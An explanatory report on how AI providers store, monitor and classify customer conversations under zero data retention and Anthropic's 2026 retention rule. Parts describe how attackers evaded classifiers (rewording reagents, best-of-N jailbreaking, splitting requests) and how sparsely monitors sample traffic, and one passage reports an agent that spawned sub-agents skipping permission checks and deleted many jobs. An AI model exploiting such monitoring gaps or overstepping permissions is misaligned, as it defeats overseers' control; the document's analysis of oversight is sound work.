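# Retaining AI user logs for safety monitoring under the privacy rules of health care, finance and law

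## What AI providers store, for how long, and what zero data retention means

Companies that run large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually store what customers send and what the model answers. They keep most of it for about 30 days and search it for signs of fraud, hacking and other uses that their rules forbid. Hospitals, banks and law firms often want the provider to keep nothing, because these records contain patients' notes, account details and clients' secrets. *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, described storage by the provider as awkward to approve under European data protection law and under the rules for health and financial records.

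The dispute grew in June 2026, when Anthropic, which makes Claude, began to require 30 days of storage for conversations with its most capable models, even for customers whose conversations it had not stored before. An anonymous adviser to businesses said in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". In August, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, restated in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep offering processing without storage. Each company has since designed a system meant to let it monitor conversations without giving its staff readable copies. OpenAI's is Private Safety Processing (PSP), and Anthropic's is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026).

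### Who handles a request

Up to four parties are involved in a request to an AI model. The end user, such as a doctor, types the request. The customer organisation, here the hospital, holds the contract, and its software sends the request on. The model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, built the model. There may also be a cloud platform between the hospital and the provider, which rents out several providers' models. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a large example.

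Which company handles a customer's data depends on how the customer reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor (the European legal term for a party that handles personal data on another's behalf) when a customer uses Anthropic's own API, the interface through which the customer's software reaches the model. Anthropic is also the processor for Claude Platform on AWS, but AWS is the processor when a customer uses the same model through Amazon Bedrock. A purchasing department could easily confuse the two Amazon options.

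### The kinds of stored data

Customer content means the prompts, files and model outputs themselves. Providers store it for two purposes, which OpenAI's developer guide to data controls calls abuse monitoring and application state. Abuse monitoring logs are records of requests that the provider uses to enforce its rules, and by default they can contain prompts and responses. Application state is the data a feature must store to work, such as a conversation the user may reopen later or a batch of documents to be processed overnight. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days for this purpose. On its enterprise plan, it keeps saved data indefinitely unless the customer sets a period.

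Other records describe a conversation without reproducing it. Metadata covers the account, the time, the amount of text and the bill. Classifier results are scores from automated systems that check a request or response for signs of a defined kind of misuse. Although a score can be very short, a reader could learn a good deal about a clinic's patients from a run of high self-harm scores on its account.

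The distinction between content and metadata also affects schemas, the templates developers can use to fix the format of a model's answer. OpenAI classes schemas as "system data", outside customer content. Anthropic caches them separately from messages and warns health organisations not to put patient information in them, because the cached copies lack the protection that prompts and responses get. A developer who includes a diagnosis in a schema can therefore remove that protection without noticing.

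### Four promises that sound alike

A **no-training** commitment means that the provider will not use customer content to improve its models. OpenAI has applied this to its API since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic requires the customer's express permission. Both companies make this promise about data they store. Forlini reports that executives fear their trade secrets will reach competitors. Much of that fear is about training and product development, so a shorter storage period would only partly address it.

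**No human review** means that the provider may store the content, but its staff will not read it. For models under its 30-day rule, Anthropic states in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can still open one through a controlled path, for example after an automated system has flagged it as possible misuse, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

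With **no storage**, the provider keeps no customer content after it answers the request. The model still has to process the text, and classifiers can still score it before the provider deletes it.

**No access** means that the provider's staff cannot read the content even if they want to. This requires technical measures, such as encryption keys that only the customer controls, because a contract alone cannot prevent access. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS describes Bedrock as having a "zero operator access" design, but its abuse rules for particular models allow for AWS staff to review flagged traffic, so the phrase does not rule out all staff access.

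### Default periods

By default, OpenAI writes an abuse monitoring log for all use of its API and keeps it for up to 30 days. It can keep the log longer if the law requires this or if OpenAI judges that doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. Application state, such as saved responses and files, has separate retention periods. The Responses API, which generates answers, stores response data for at least 30 days unless the developer sets the `store` parameter to false. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and saved conversations until someone deletes them. For audio transcription, however, it keeps neither abuse monitoring logs nor application state.

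OpenAI's `store` parameter governs only application state, so a request with `store` set to false still enters the company's abuse monitoring log. AWS similarly warns Bedrock customers in *Data retention* that some models may retain data for safety review even when `store` is false, and that customers cannot retrieve that copy.

Anthropic describes its default in two ways that are hard to reconcile. *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to its developer documentation, Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, yet the setting customers see there is called "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". A cautious customer would assume 30 days until its contract shows otherwise.

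Flagged material is kept much longer. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as a breach of its rules, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. It keeps feedback that users send, for example with the thumbs-down button, for five years. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, criticizes these clauses, arguing that every major provider has broad security exceptions that override its deletion policy. The paper predates the 2026 changes, but both companies' terms still contain the exceptions it objects to.

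On Amazon Bedrock, the customer picks a mode, and each model accepts only certain modes. Under `none`, AWS writes nothing to durable storage. Under `default`, the model's own policy applies, and AWS may keep data to prevent abuse. Under `aws_review`, AWS staff may also read that data. The model provider does not receive the content in any of these modes. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 accept `none`, and AWS stores nothing for them whichever mode the customer picks. Claude Fable 5 and its successors accept only the modes that permit human review, so AWS keeps their traffic for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, also for up to 30 days.

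### Zero data retention and Modified Abuse Monitoring

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider does not store customer content after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions. OpenAI also offers a weaker arrangement, Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both exclude customer content from abuse monitoring logs. ZDR also makes the API treat the `store` parameter as false, even when a developer has set it to true. Modified Abuse Monitoring still allows the API to store application state, so customers can use every feature that depends on storage.

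Neither zero data retention nor Modified Abuse Monitoring comes with an ordinary account. OpenAI has to approve the customer, which must accept additional requirements and take responsibility for its users' conduct, including any moderation and reporting that the law demands. Some of the work of preventing misuse therefore moves from OpenAI to the hospital or bank. An organisation that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe also needs approval for one of these arrangements or one of OpenAI's two substitutes for them.

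Anthropic also reviews each request for ZDR and enables it one organisation at a time, so a hospital group with five accounts has to make five requests. The arrangement covers eligible parts of the API, and the coding tool Claude Code when it runs on a commercial API key. Qualified enterprise customers can get a separate ZDR arrangement for Claude Code. ZDR does not cover the ordinary chat windows of Claude's team and enterprise plans. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (2025), a comparison of commercial products, reported much the same boundary a year earlier. A law firm can therefore have a ZDR agreement for the software it builds while its lawyers use a chat product that stores their conversations.

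### What zero data retention leaves out

The largest gap in zero data retention (ZDR) is features that cannot work without storage, which at both companies include file uploads and batch jobs. Anthropic lets API customers with ZDR use these features. The feature's own storage period then applies, and Anthropic treats this as the customer's choice to step outside the arrangement. For Claude Code on enterprise plans, it instead switches off features that need stored conversations. Letting the requests through is riskier for a large organisation, where the developer who calls the file service may never have read the agreement.

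To avoid repeating work on a long prompt, providers cache the intermediate numbers that the model computed from it. OpenAI may keep these in encrypted form on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours, whether or not the customer has zero data retention. Anthropic keeps them in memory and deletes them promptly when the cache expires.

When a model sends data to an outside service, for example through an MCP server (a connector that lets a model use another company's tool), the company that runs the service sets the rules for that data, including how long to keep it.

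Classifier results survive as well. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers so that it can enforce its rules.

The two companies differ most on flagged content. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its systems flag them, even under ZDR. It may also keep data when the law requires it. OpenAI's standing exception is much narrower, covering only images that a classifier has marked as possible child sexual abuse material. If a hospital's text note about a patient were wrongly flagged, Anthropic could therefore keep it under ZDR, while OpenAI's standing exception would not apply.

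Either company can also withhold ZDR from particular models, so a customer that has ZDR now cannot assume it will cover future models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models that require 30 days of storage by default, although eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without it. OpenAI may, with written notice, make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer. It may then keep the content in encrypted logs that its staff do not review unless the law requires it. Where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risk, it may instead keep and read the content its classifiers flag.

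### A patient note, one hour and one month later

Suppose a doctor clicks "summarise" in a hospital's record system, and the hospital's software sends the note as text to OpenAI's Responses API. The developers have left `store` unset. OpenAI returns a summary within seconds. The table shows what OpenAI then holds under its published rules.

| Arrangement | One hour later | On day 31 |
|---|---|---|
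| Default | Note and summary in the abuse monitoring log; response data in application state; perhaps an encrypted cache | Log entry gone, unless law or a safety concern extends it; response data past its 30-day minimum and due for deletion |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring, `store` unset | No customer content in the log; response data in application state; perhaps an encrypted cache | Response data past its 30-day minimum and due for deletion |
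| Modified Abuse Monitoring, `store` set to false | Perhaps an encrypted cache | No customer content |
| ZDR | Perhaps an encrypted cache | No customer content |

The row for Modified Abuse Monitoring with `store` unset is most likely to surprise a hospital. Even if the hospital has negotiated an exemption from monitoring logs, OpenAI keeps the response to a patient's note for a month because the hospital's code doesn't set `store`. ZDR removes that risk by ignoring the setting. In all four rows, OpenAI can also have usage and billing records, which contain no customer content.

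Small changes to the software affect what OpenAI stores and for how long. If the developers upload the note as a file and then refer to it, OpenAI keeps the file until someone deletes it or it expires, with or without ZDR. If they run the request in background mode, which lets the software collect a slow answer later, OpenAI stores the response on disk for roughly ten minutes.

If the hospital sent the same note to an older Claude model under Anthropic's ZDR arrangement, Anthropic would not store the text after the reply, but it would keep the classifier's result. If the classifier flagged the note, rightly or wrongly, Anthropic could keep the note and the summary for two years. The hospital keeps its own copy of the note in the patient's record whichever company it chooses.

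## Checking each request while it is being processed

A provider can screen each request while the model works on it, even under zero data retention (ZDR), because checking a single request doesn't require stored conversations. Anthropic applies its real-time classifiers to all traffic, including traffic from ZDR customers, and OpenAI says its existing checks for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction on its own.

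### Scoring the request and the answer

Classifiers first score the prompt when a request arrives. On Anthropic's Fable models, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A doctor who attaches a toxicology report to a routine question could therefore trigger a classifier with text that someone else wrote.

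Providers use two kinds of classifier. A text classifier is a second language model, usually smaller than the main one, that processes the conversation and produces a score. An activation probe is a far smaller program that processes the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). Because the main model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds very little computation.

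Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that Anthropic built for Claude. For each token, the probe multiplies the model's activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. It averages over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not raise an alarm, and it carries only a single number from each token to the next. They estimate that such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on a mid-sized open model, while running even a small language model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

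*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to generalize to long ones. This matters to anyone who sends long medical records or contracts.

Scoring continues while the model writes. Anthropic's older classifiers judged the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers exploited this, for example by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that scores the answer together with the prompt. Testers then found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 before, but the new classifier took 50% more computing.

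To reduce computing costs, Anthropic runs the probe first. It scores every exchange and sends only those above a threshold to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score combines the scores from the probe and the classifier. Because a high probe score leads to a second check rather than a refusal, Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

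OpenAI's design is similar. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier determines whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a specially trained language model identifies which category of threat the answer falls into and blocks high-risk answers. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, activation classifiers can also pause an answer partway through while a separate check runs. The answer resumes if the check finds nothing wrong.

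### Answering, refusing or switching models

When OpenAI's API blocks a request for cybersecurity reasons, it returns an error, sometimes partway through a streamed answer. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, ZDR organisations get these blocks on individual requests in addition to the account restrictions that all customers face. This is probably because OpenAI cannot go back to a ZDR customer's request later, so it has to act while it still has the text.

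When Fable's classifiers block a request, Anthropic often passes it to a less capable model. A biology or chemistry question may go to Opus 5, and a question about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no substitute answer. The switch happens automatically in Anthropic's apps, but API customers have to set it up. Until they do, a blocked request comes back with a normal success code and a field giving the reason the model stopped. Hospital software that ignores this field could show a doctor an empty summary with no explanation.

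Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same mechanism running on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which are not Covered Models. A customer that avoids Fable to keep ZDR will therefore still encounter it. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those in biology, to make coordinated attacks on its classifiers harder, so a customer can pay for a question that a classifier blocked by mistake.

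### What remains after the text is gone

After an exchange, a provider with a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement normally discards the text but may keep the result of the safety check, as Anthropic does with its classifier results. OpenAI classes such results as metadata derived from customer content.

OpenAI also restricts access when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes certain thresholds, including for ZDR customers. Such a threshold requires some running record, even if it is only a count. The restriction can apply to a single end user if the customer sends a `safety_identifier`, a code that distinguishes its users from each other. Otherwise it can apply to the whole organisation. A hospital that connects 3,000 doctors through one account without identifiers risks losing access for all of them because of one person's requests. The restrictions last seven days unless the customer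 appeals successfully.

Storing only the verdict on each request preserves little information. Suppose a law firm's record shows 40 cybersecurity flags from one user in one night. The provider can distinguish this from an isolated flag, but without the text of the requests it cannot tell whether the user was attacking a company or preparing a case about an attack.

### How well the classifiers perform

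The best evidence on false alarms comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in shadow mode, scoring live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate is at most 0.05%. The system adds roughly 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness.

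The 0.05% figure applies to a classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on an older model and does not carry over to Fable. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In June 2026, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An August update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Queries about professional virology, toxicology and drug design stayed blocked. For cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 and expects its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work.

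OpenAI's combined system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a test set that OpenAI made deliberately difficult. OpenAI publishes no false-positive rates, so outsiders cannot work out how many harmless requests it blocks to reach those figures. OpenAI told users in *Path to Astra* (2026) to expect its checks to slow, pause or stop some legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, meaning tricks that work across many forbidden requests, in every round of its cybersecurity testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the specific tricks, and the institute expected to find more like them.

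The most recent results suggest that probes are closing the gap with text classifiers. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe of about 350,000 parameters on the activations of Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. They split conversations into chunks and had a language model label each chunk, so that the probe could learn where the harm begins. Most earlier training data had only one label per conversation. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text classifier based on Kimi K3. It reduced the system's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but needed an extra graphics processor.

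Alfano and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. They chose difficult harmless sessions, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. Even so, a company could not refuse close to 5% of its customers' work.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of them seriously harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then raises about 10,000 false flags a day, so only about 1 flag in 106 is correct.

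Better classifiers help, but the false-positive rate has to fall a long way. The table keeps the other assumptions fixed.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False flags a day | Correct flags a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | about 1 in 54 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | about 1 in 2 |

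The result also depends heavily on how common the misuse is. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated from ChatGPT conversations that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's turns would break the company's harassment rules. At that rate, the classifier in the example would produce about 820 correct flags a day, or about 1 in every 13 flags. The strictest classifiers exist to stop attempts to build biological weapons, which are presumably far rarer than harassment.

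A provider can tolerate this many false flags if a flag only means that a weaker model answers. The user gets a somewhat worse answer but is not accused of anything. Before closing an account or reporting a customer to the police, the provider needs more information, because almost all of the flags are on innocent people. It could look at what the user asked before, what the project is for, or what a trained person makes of the conversation. At two minutes a flag, reviewing 10,095 flags would take about 42 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and they would find 95 real cases.

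Under ZDR those reviewers would have nothing to read, because the provider has discarded the text. The customer may still have a copy, but the reviewers would need the customer to share it. Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged sessions solves part of this problem but reduces privacy. If Anthropic kept every conversation flagged at the rates in the example, about 99 in 100 stored conversations would be harmless.

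Providers can also collect context before any request arrives. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies security professionals and organisations, then lets them do work that its classifiers would otherwise block. Anthropic has a similar cybersecurity programme for its Opus models. Knowing who the customer is makes some flags easier to judge without storing a conversation, but customers approved for Trusted Access still have to arrange ZDR separately.

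### Images that may show child abuse

OpenAI scans images and files for possible child sexual abuse material as customers submit them. It keeps flagged images, even under zero data retention (ZDR), so that a member of staff can review each one. The company says the law requires it and other providers of frontier models to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

The reporting duty makes the base-rate problem more serious because a mistaken report could lead police to investigate an innocent person. A human reviewer can check a flagged image only if the company still has it. Children's hospitals have the most reason to plan for this exception, since a clinical photograph of an injury or a skin condition might set off the classifier, and OpenAI's staff would then see a patient's picture.

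### What a single request can reveal

Checking a single request works well when the text itself reveals the harm, as when somebody asks outright for malware. SC Media reported in *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* that Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 blocked every offensive hacking task in tests where nobody tried to evade them. When automated attackers had up to 400 turns and could go back a step each time a classifier blocked them, they succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic noted that most of these tasks were simple.

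The classifiers can score the earlier turns of a conversation as well as the latest message, because the model needs those turns to reply. Anthropic tells Fable users that switching back to Fable after a block may trigger the same block again if the original request is still in the conversation. An attacker therefore gains less by spreading a request over 50 messages in one conversation than by spreading it over 50 separate conversations.

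However much it improves, a classifier that sees only a request's text must give identical texts the same score, whoever sends them. A bank's security team and a thief could both ask for help scanning the same server for weaknesses. Alfano and colleagues class network scanning as harmful only when the purpose is malicious, and the purpose may not appear in the request. The threats listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include users who combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions or accounts, into a harmful whole. If a classifier correctly passes every step, there are no flags to count.

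OpenAI faces the same limit when it monitors its own agents for actions that the user did not authorise. Some requests to its API carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor checks each of these requests and can send an alert, but it cannot link them into one sequence of actions or pause the conversation automatically.

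## Searching stored conversations for patterns of misuse

In August 2026 Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of harm that no single request reveals. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for a cyberattack (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

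To connect the two conversations, the provider has to keep some information about the first until the second arrives. Cross-request monitoring makes such connections by comparing many requests across time, sessions or accounts. It usually searches stored customer content.

### From a stored request to a closed account

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its full procedure, but their policies show the main steps. The provider first logs each request's prompt, answer, account and time, along with any classifier scores. The retention period limits what the later steps can find, since a 30-day log never holds all of a six-week campaign.

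Automated systems then score the stored conversations. No user is waiting for an answer, so the provider can use a larger model than it would for a real-time check and give it more text to read. This is expensive, so the provider may score only a sample. The best-documented example is Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use of Claude, which the company described in an August risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, Claude Opus 4.8 reads 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents take in other software, but only 0.2% of most other internal API traffic in which a model uses tools. A second stage removes false positives and leaves about 50 sequences of actions a week for researchers to read.

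Those rates may not apply to customers' traffic, but they show how much sampling can miss. A monitor that checks 1 request in 500 has only about an 8% chance of checking any part of a 40-request attack.

Storage also lets the provider check old conversations for misuse. For almost a year, until April 2026, Anthropic did not apply the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests to traffic from outside workers who rate its models' answers. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of their flags. Because Anthropic had stored the transcripts, it could later run a new classifier over them, and it found no evidence of worrying misuse, according to ai.rud.is.

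The next step is to link requests that belong together. The simplest link is a shared account or user identifier. Timing is another, for example when an account suddenly sends hundreds of requests late at night, when it is normally quiet. A system can also link requests by similarity. It converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then measures how close two lists are. Comparing every pair of requests is impractical, because at 10 million requests a day, a 30-day log holds 300 million requests and about 45 quadrillion pairs. A provider therefore has to narrow the search first, perhaps to one account or to requests that already have a fairly high score.

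Linking requests by account can make flags far more reliable. Take the earlier example of a provider that handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, with a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Suppose every account sends 20 requests a day and all the harmful ones come from five accounts. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least three flags in a day, it will almost certainly catch all five. If the classifier's errors are independent, the provider will investigate an innocent account only about once every two days.

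Errors are rarely independent, though. A toxicology laboratory or a bank's security team may trigger the same classifier every day because its normal work resembles misuse. If 1 account in 10,000 does this, the provider gets 50 more false alarms a day, and the share of investigations that find real misuse falls from about 9 in 10 to about 1 in 11.

A provider may keep flag counts even under zero data retention (ZDR), but these counts can look the same for a laboratory and an attacker, so the provider needs the stored text to tell the two users apart.

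When the linked requests look suspicious enough, the system flags them, and the provider may send the conversations to a human reviewer. The reviewer can read the flagged conversation and those around it, and consider whether the account's stated business explains them. If several accounts seem to belong to one actor, investigators can treat them as one case. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) gives such actors internal labels, which it calls Generative Threat Groups.

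Enforcement ranges from blocking one kind of request to closing an account, and the law sometimes requires a report. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Most did not depend on monitoring across requests, because they came from checks that work on one file at a time. Anthropic made 12,614 reports after matching files against known images and 2,018 after a classifier identified new ones. Another 193 concerned matters such as grooming, enticement or trafficking, which may become clear only over a longer exchange.

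At the end of the retention period, the provider deletes whatever it has no further reason to keep. Conversations that its systems have flagged can be kept much longer.

### Misuse that shows up across requests

One pattern of misuse is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits the same request in slightly different words, often hundreds of times, until the model answers. If each variation had an independent 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, at least one of 300 would succeed about 78% of the time. A provider can detect the run of refusals from classifier results alone, but it needs the stored text to learn which variation succeeded and to repair the classifier.

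Harmful work split into innocent-looking parts, as in Houze's example, is much harder to find, because the only evidence may be how the requests fit together. A security consultant testing a client's defences could ask the same questions in the same order, so even a system with the full text may need information about the customer that isn't in the conversations.

To detect coordinated accounts, a provider has to compare customers with one another. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that a single interaction does not reveal, along with repeated probing of safeguards and threats disguised as routine research. A related case is distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. A successful attempt requires roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, according to Anthropic's risk report as described by ai.rud.is, and any one of them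 may look like an ordinary request. This is the most intrusive kind of monitoring for innocent customers, because a system may have to compare their conversations with those of strangers.

Searching stored conversations benefits the customer most directly when credentials have been stolen. A thief who obtains a hospital's API key can use the model at the hospital's expense, or use it to attack the hospital's systems, staff and patients. Anthropic has seen such attacks and, ai.rud.is reports, caught several only by looking across many requests over time. The thief can contact the provider directly, bypassing the hospital's software, so the provider may hold the only record of what the thief asked. However, changes in the volume, timing or location of requests would often show up in metadata, without anyone reading a conversation.

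AI agents can also act beyond their instructions when the user has done nothing wrong. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. In a similar case inside Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and it started further agents that skipped the normal permission checks. The company found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because its monitoring did not cover those agents. A log would have helped explain the deletion, though it would not have prevented it.

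### Anthropic's rule of June 9, 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it announced that it would require 30-day retention for all traffic on such models, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, some of which Anthropic lifts in Mythos 5 for approved partners.

The rule also covers later models of similar or greater ability. Anthropic at first listed only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as Covered Models. It added the 5.1 versions on August 31 and the 5.2 versions on November 9, so the list now has six models.

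The rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Organisations that had ZDR on Anthropic's own platform, in Claude Code, or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry had to turn storage on before they could use a Covered Model. On Anthropic's platform, they can do this for one workspace, a separate area within an account, and keep ZDR in the others. On Microsoft Foundry, they have to create a separate Azure subscription.

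Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explained that the company keeps data mainly to detect attacks that become visible only across several requests, and mentioned state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and reworded requests. The launch announcement added that the data would help the company find and reduce false positives. This could benefit ordinary users, since engineers can correct a classifier more easily when they can see what it wrongly blocked.

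Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. This would presumably still allow it to improve a safety classifier with customers' text, so a customer that wants its text kept out of all model development should ask about classifiers too.

Anthropic has since changed several of the terms. The table compares the text of June 10 with the current version.

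| Term | June 10, 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a conversation | After a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled path, "for example" after an automated flag for potential harm |
| Reviewers' tools | They prevent export, copying and downloading | No description |
| What Anthropic may keep after 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or data the law requires it to keep | Data its automated systems have flagged, or data the law requires it to keep |
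| Data from requests through Amazon Bedrock | Stays in "your AWS environment" | Stays "in AWS" |

The change to the deletion rule matters most. The older phrase, "safety investigation", suggests that a person has decided a case deserves attention. A classifier can flag a conversation without any such decision, and where misuse is rare, most flags are wrong. Under the current wording, a hospital's harmless toxicology question could stay in storage because a classifier flagged it by mistake. Anthropic still uses the older phrase in its list of Covered Models, so a customer's lawyers will find two versions of the same exception.

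The new wording on Bedrock is probably more accurate. "Your AWS environment" suggests a customer's own account, but AWS holds the safety copy and customers cannot retrieve it.

Anthropic has delivered the tamper-proof access log it promised, and reviewers cannot suppress or alter its entries. The log discourages casual snooping and gives auditors a record to examine. But customers can check the log only if they can see its entries, and Anthropic offers access transparency logs, along with customer-managed encryption keys, only to eligible organisations.

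On June 12, soon after the storage rule took effect, Anthropic withdrew both models after the US government, citing national security, ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Lutkus (2026), an attorney writing on a security company's website, noted in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 with the storage rule unchanged.

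### How customers reacted

Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day of the launch. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that the company's lawyers were studying the storage rule because of concerns about customer data and confidential information. Okemwa described a more specific worry in *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, which was that a flag could expose Microsoft's data to a rival during an investigation. Microsoft was selling access to the same model through Foundry.

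Microsoft is an imperfect example of a worried customer because it had other reasons to reduce its use of Claude. It had already announced that it would end its staff's Claude Code licences on June 30, reportedly to move employees to its own coding tool.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private test questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A test loses much of its value if the model's developer can see the questions, so the foundation had reason to refuse even without a privacy law.

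The evidence about regulated industries is broader but less precise. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, wrote that financial institutions, health providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storage violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. The claim about storage is too strong as a general statement, since the GDPR limits storage without banning it. Anthropic said only that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found models with data retention difficult to use. No published figure shows how many refused to use them.

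The consultation that followed shows how widespread the concern was. Anthropic says it spoke to a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative.

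The security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe supported the rule at first. Their endorsements appeared in Anthropic's June 9 article, a copy of which the forum user lebovic linked in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, but were gone from the June 10 text. By August, Databricks was among the early testers of OpenAI's alternative, according to The Next Web, and Stripe later endorsed Anthropic's revised system.

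### The objections and Anthropic's answers

Many critics complained that the rule overrode agreements customers had already negotiated. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) told clients that using one of the new models voided a zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026) argued that the 30-day retention period mattered less than the rule's application to customers with zero-retention agreements.

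Anthropic replied that the rule applied only to Covered Models and that existing agreements continued for all others. Customers also had to turn storage on themselves. Lutkus warned that many organisations had used Fable wrongly believing that Anthropic was storing nothing. His own description makes this unlikely, because Anthropic's servers rejected Fable requests from ZDR organisations, and Claude Code either hid the model or showed it as disabled.

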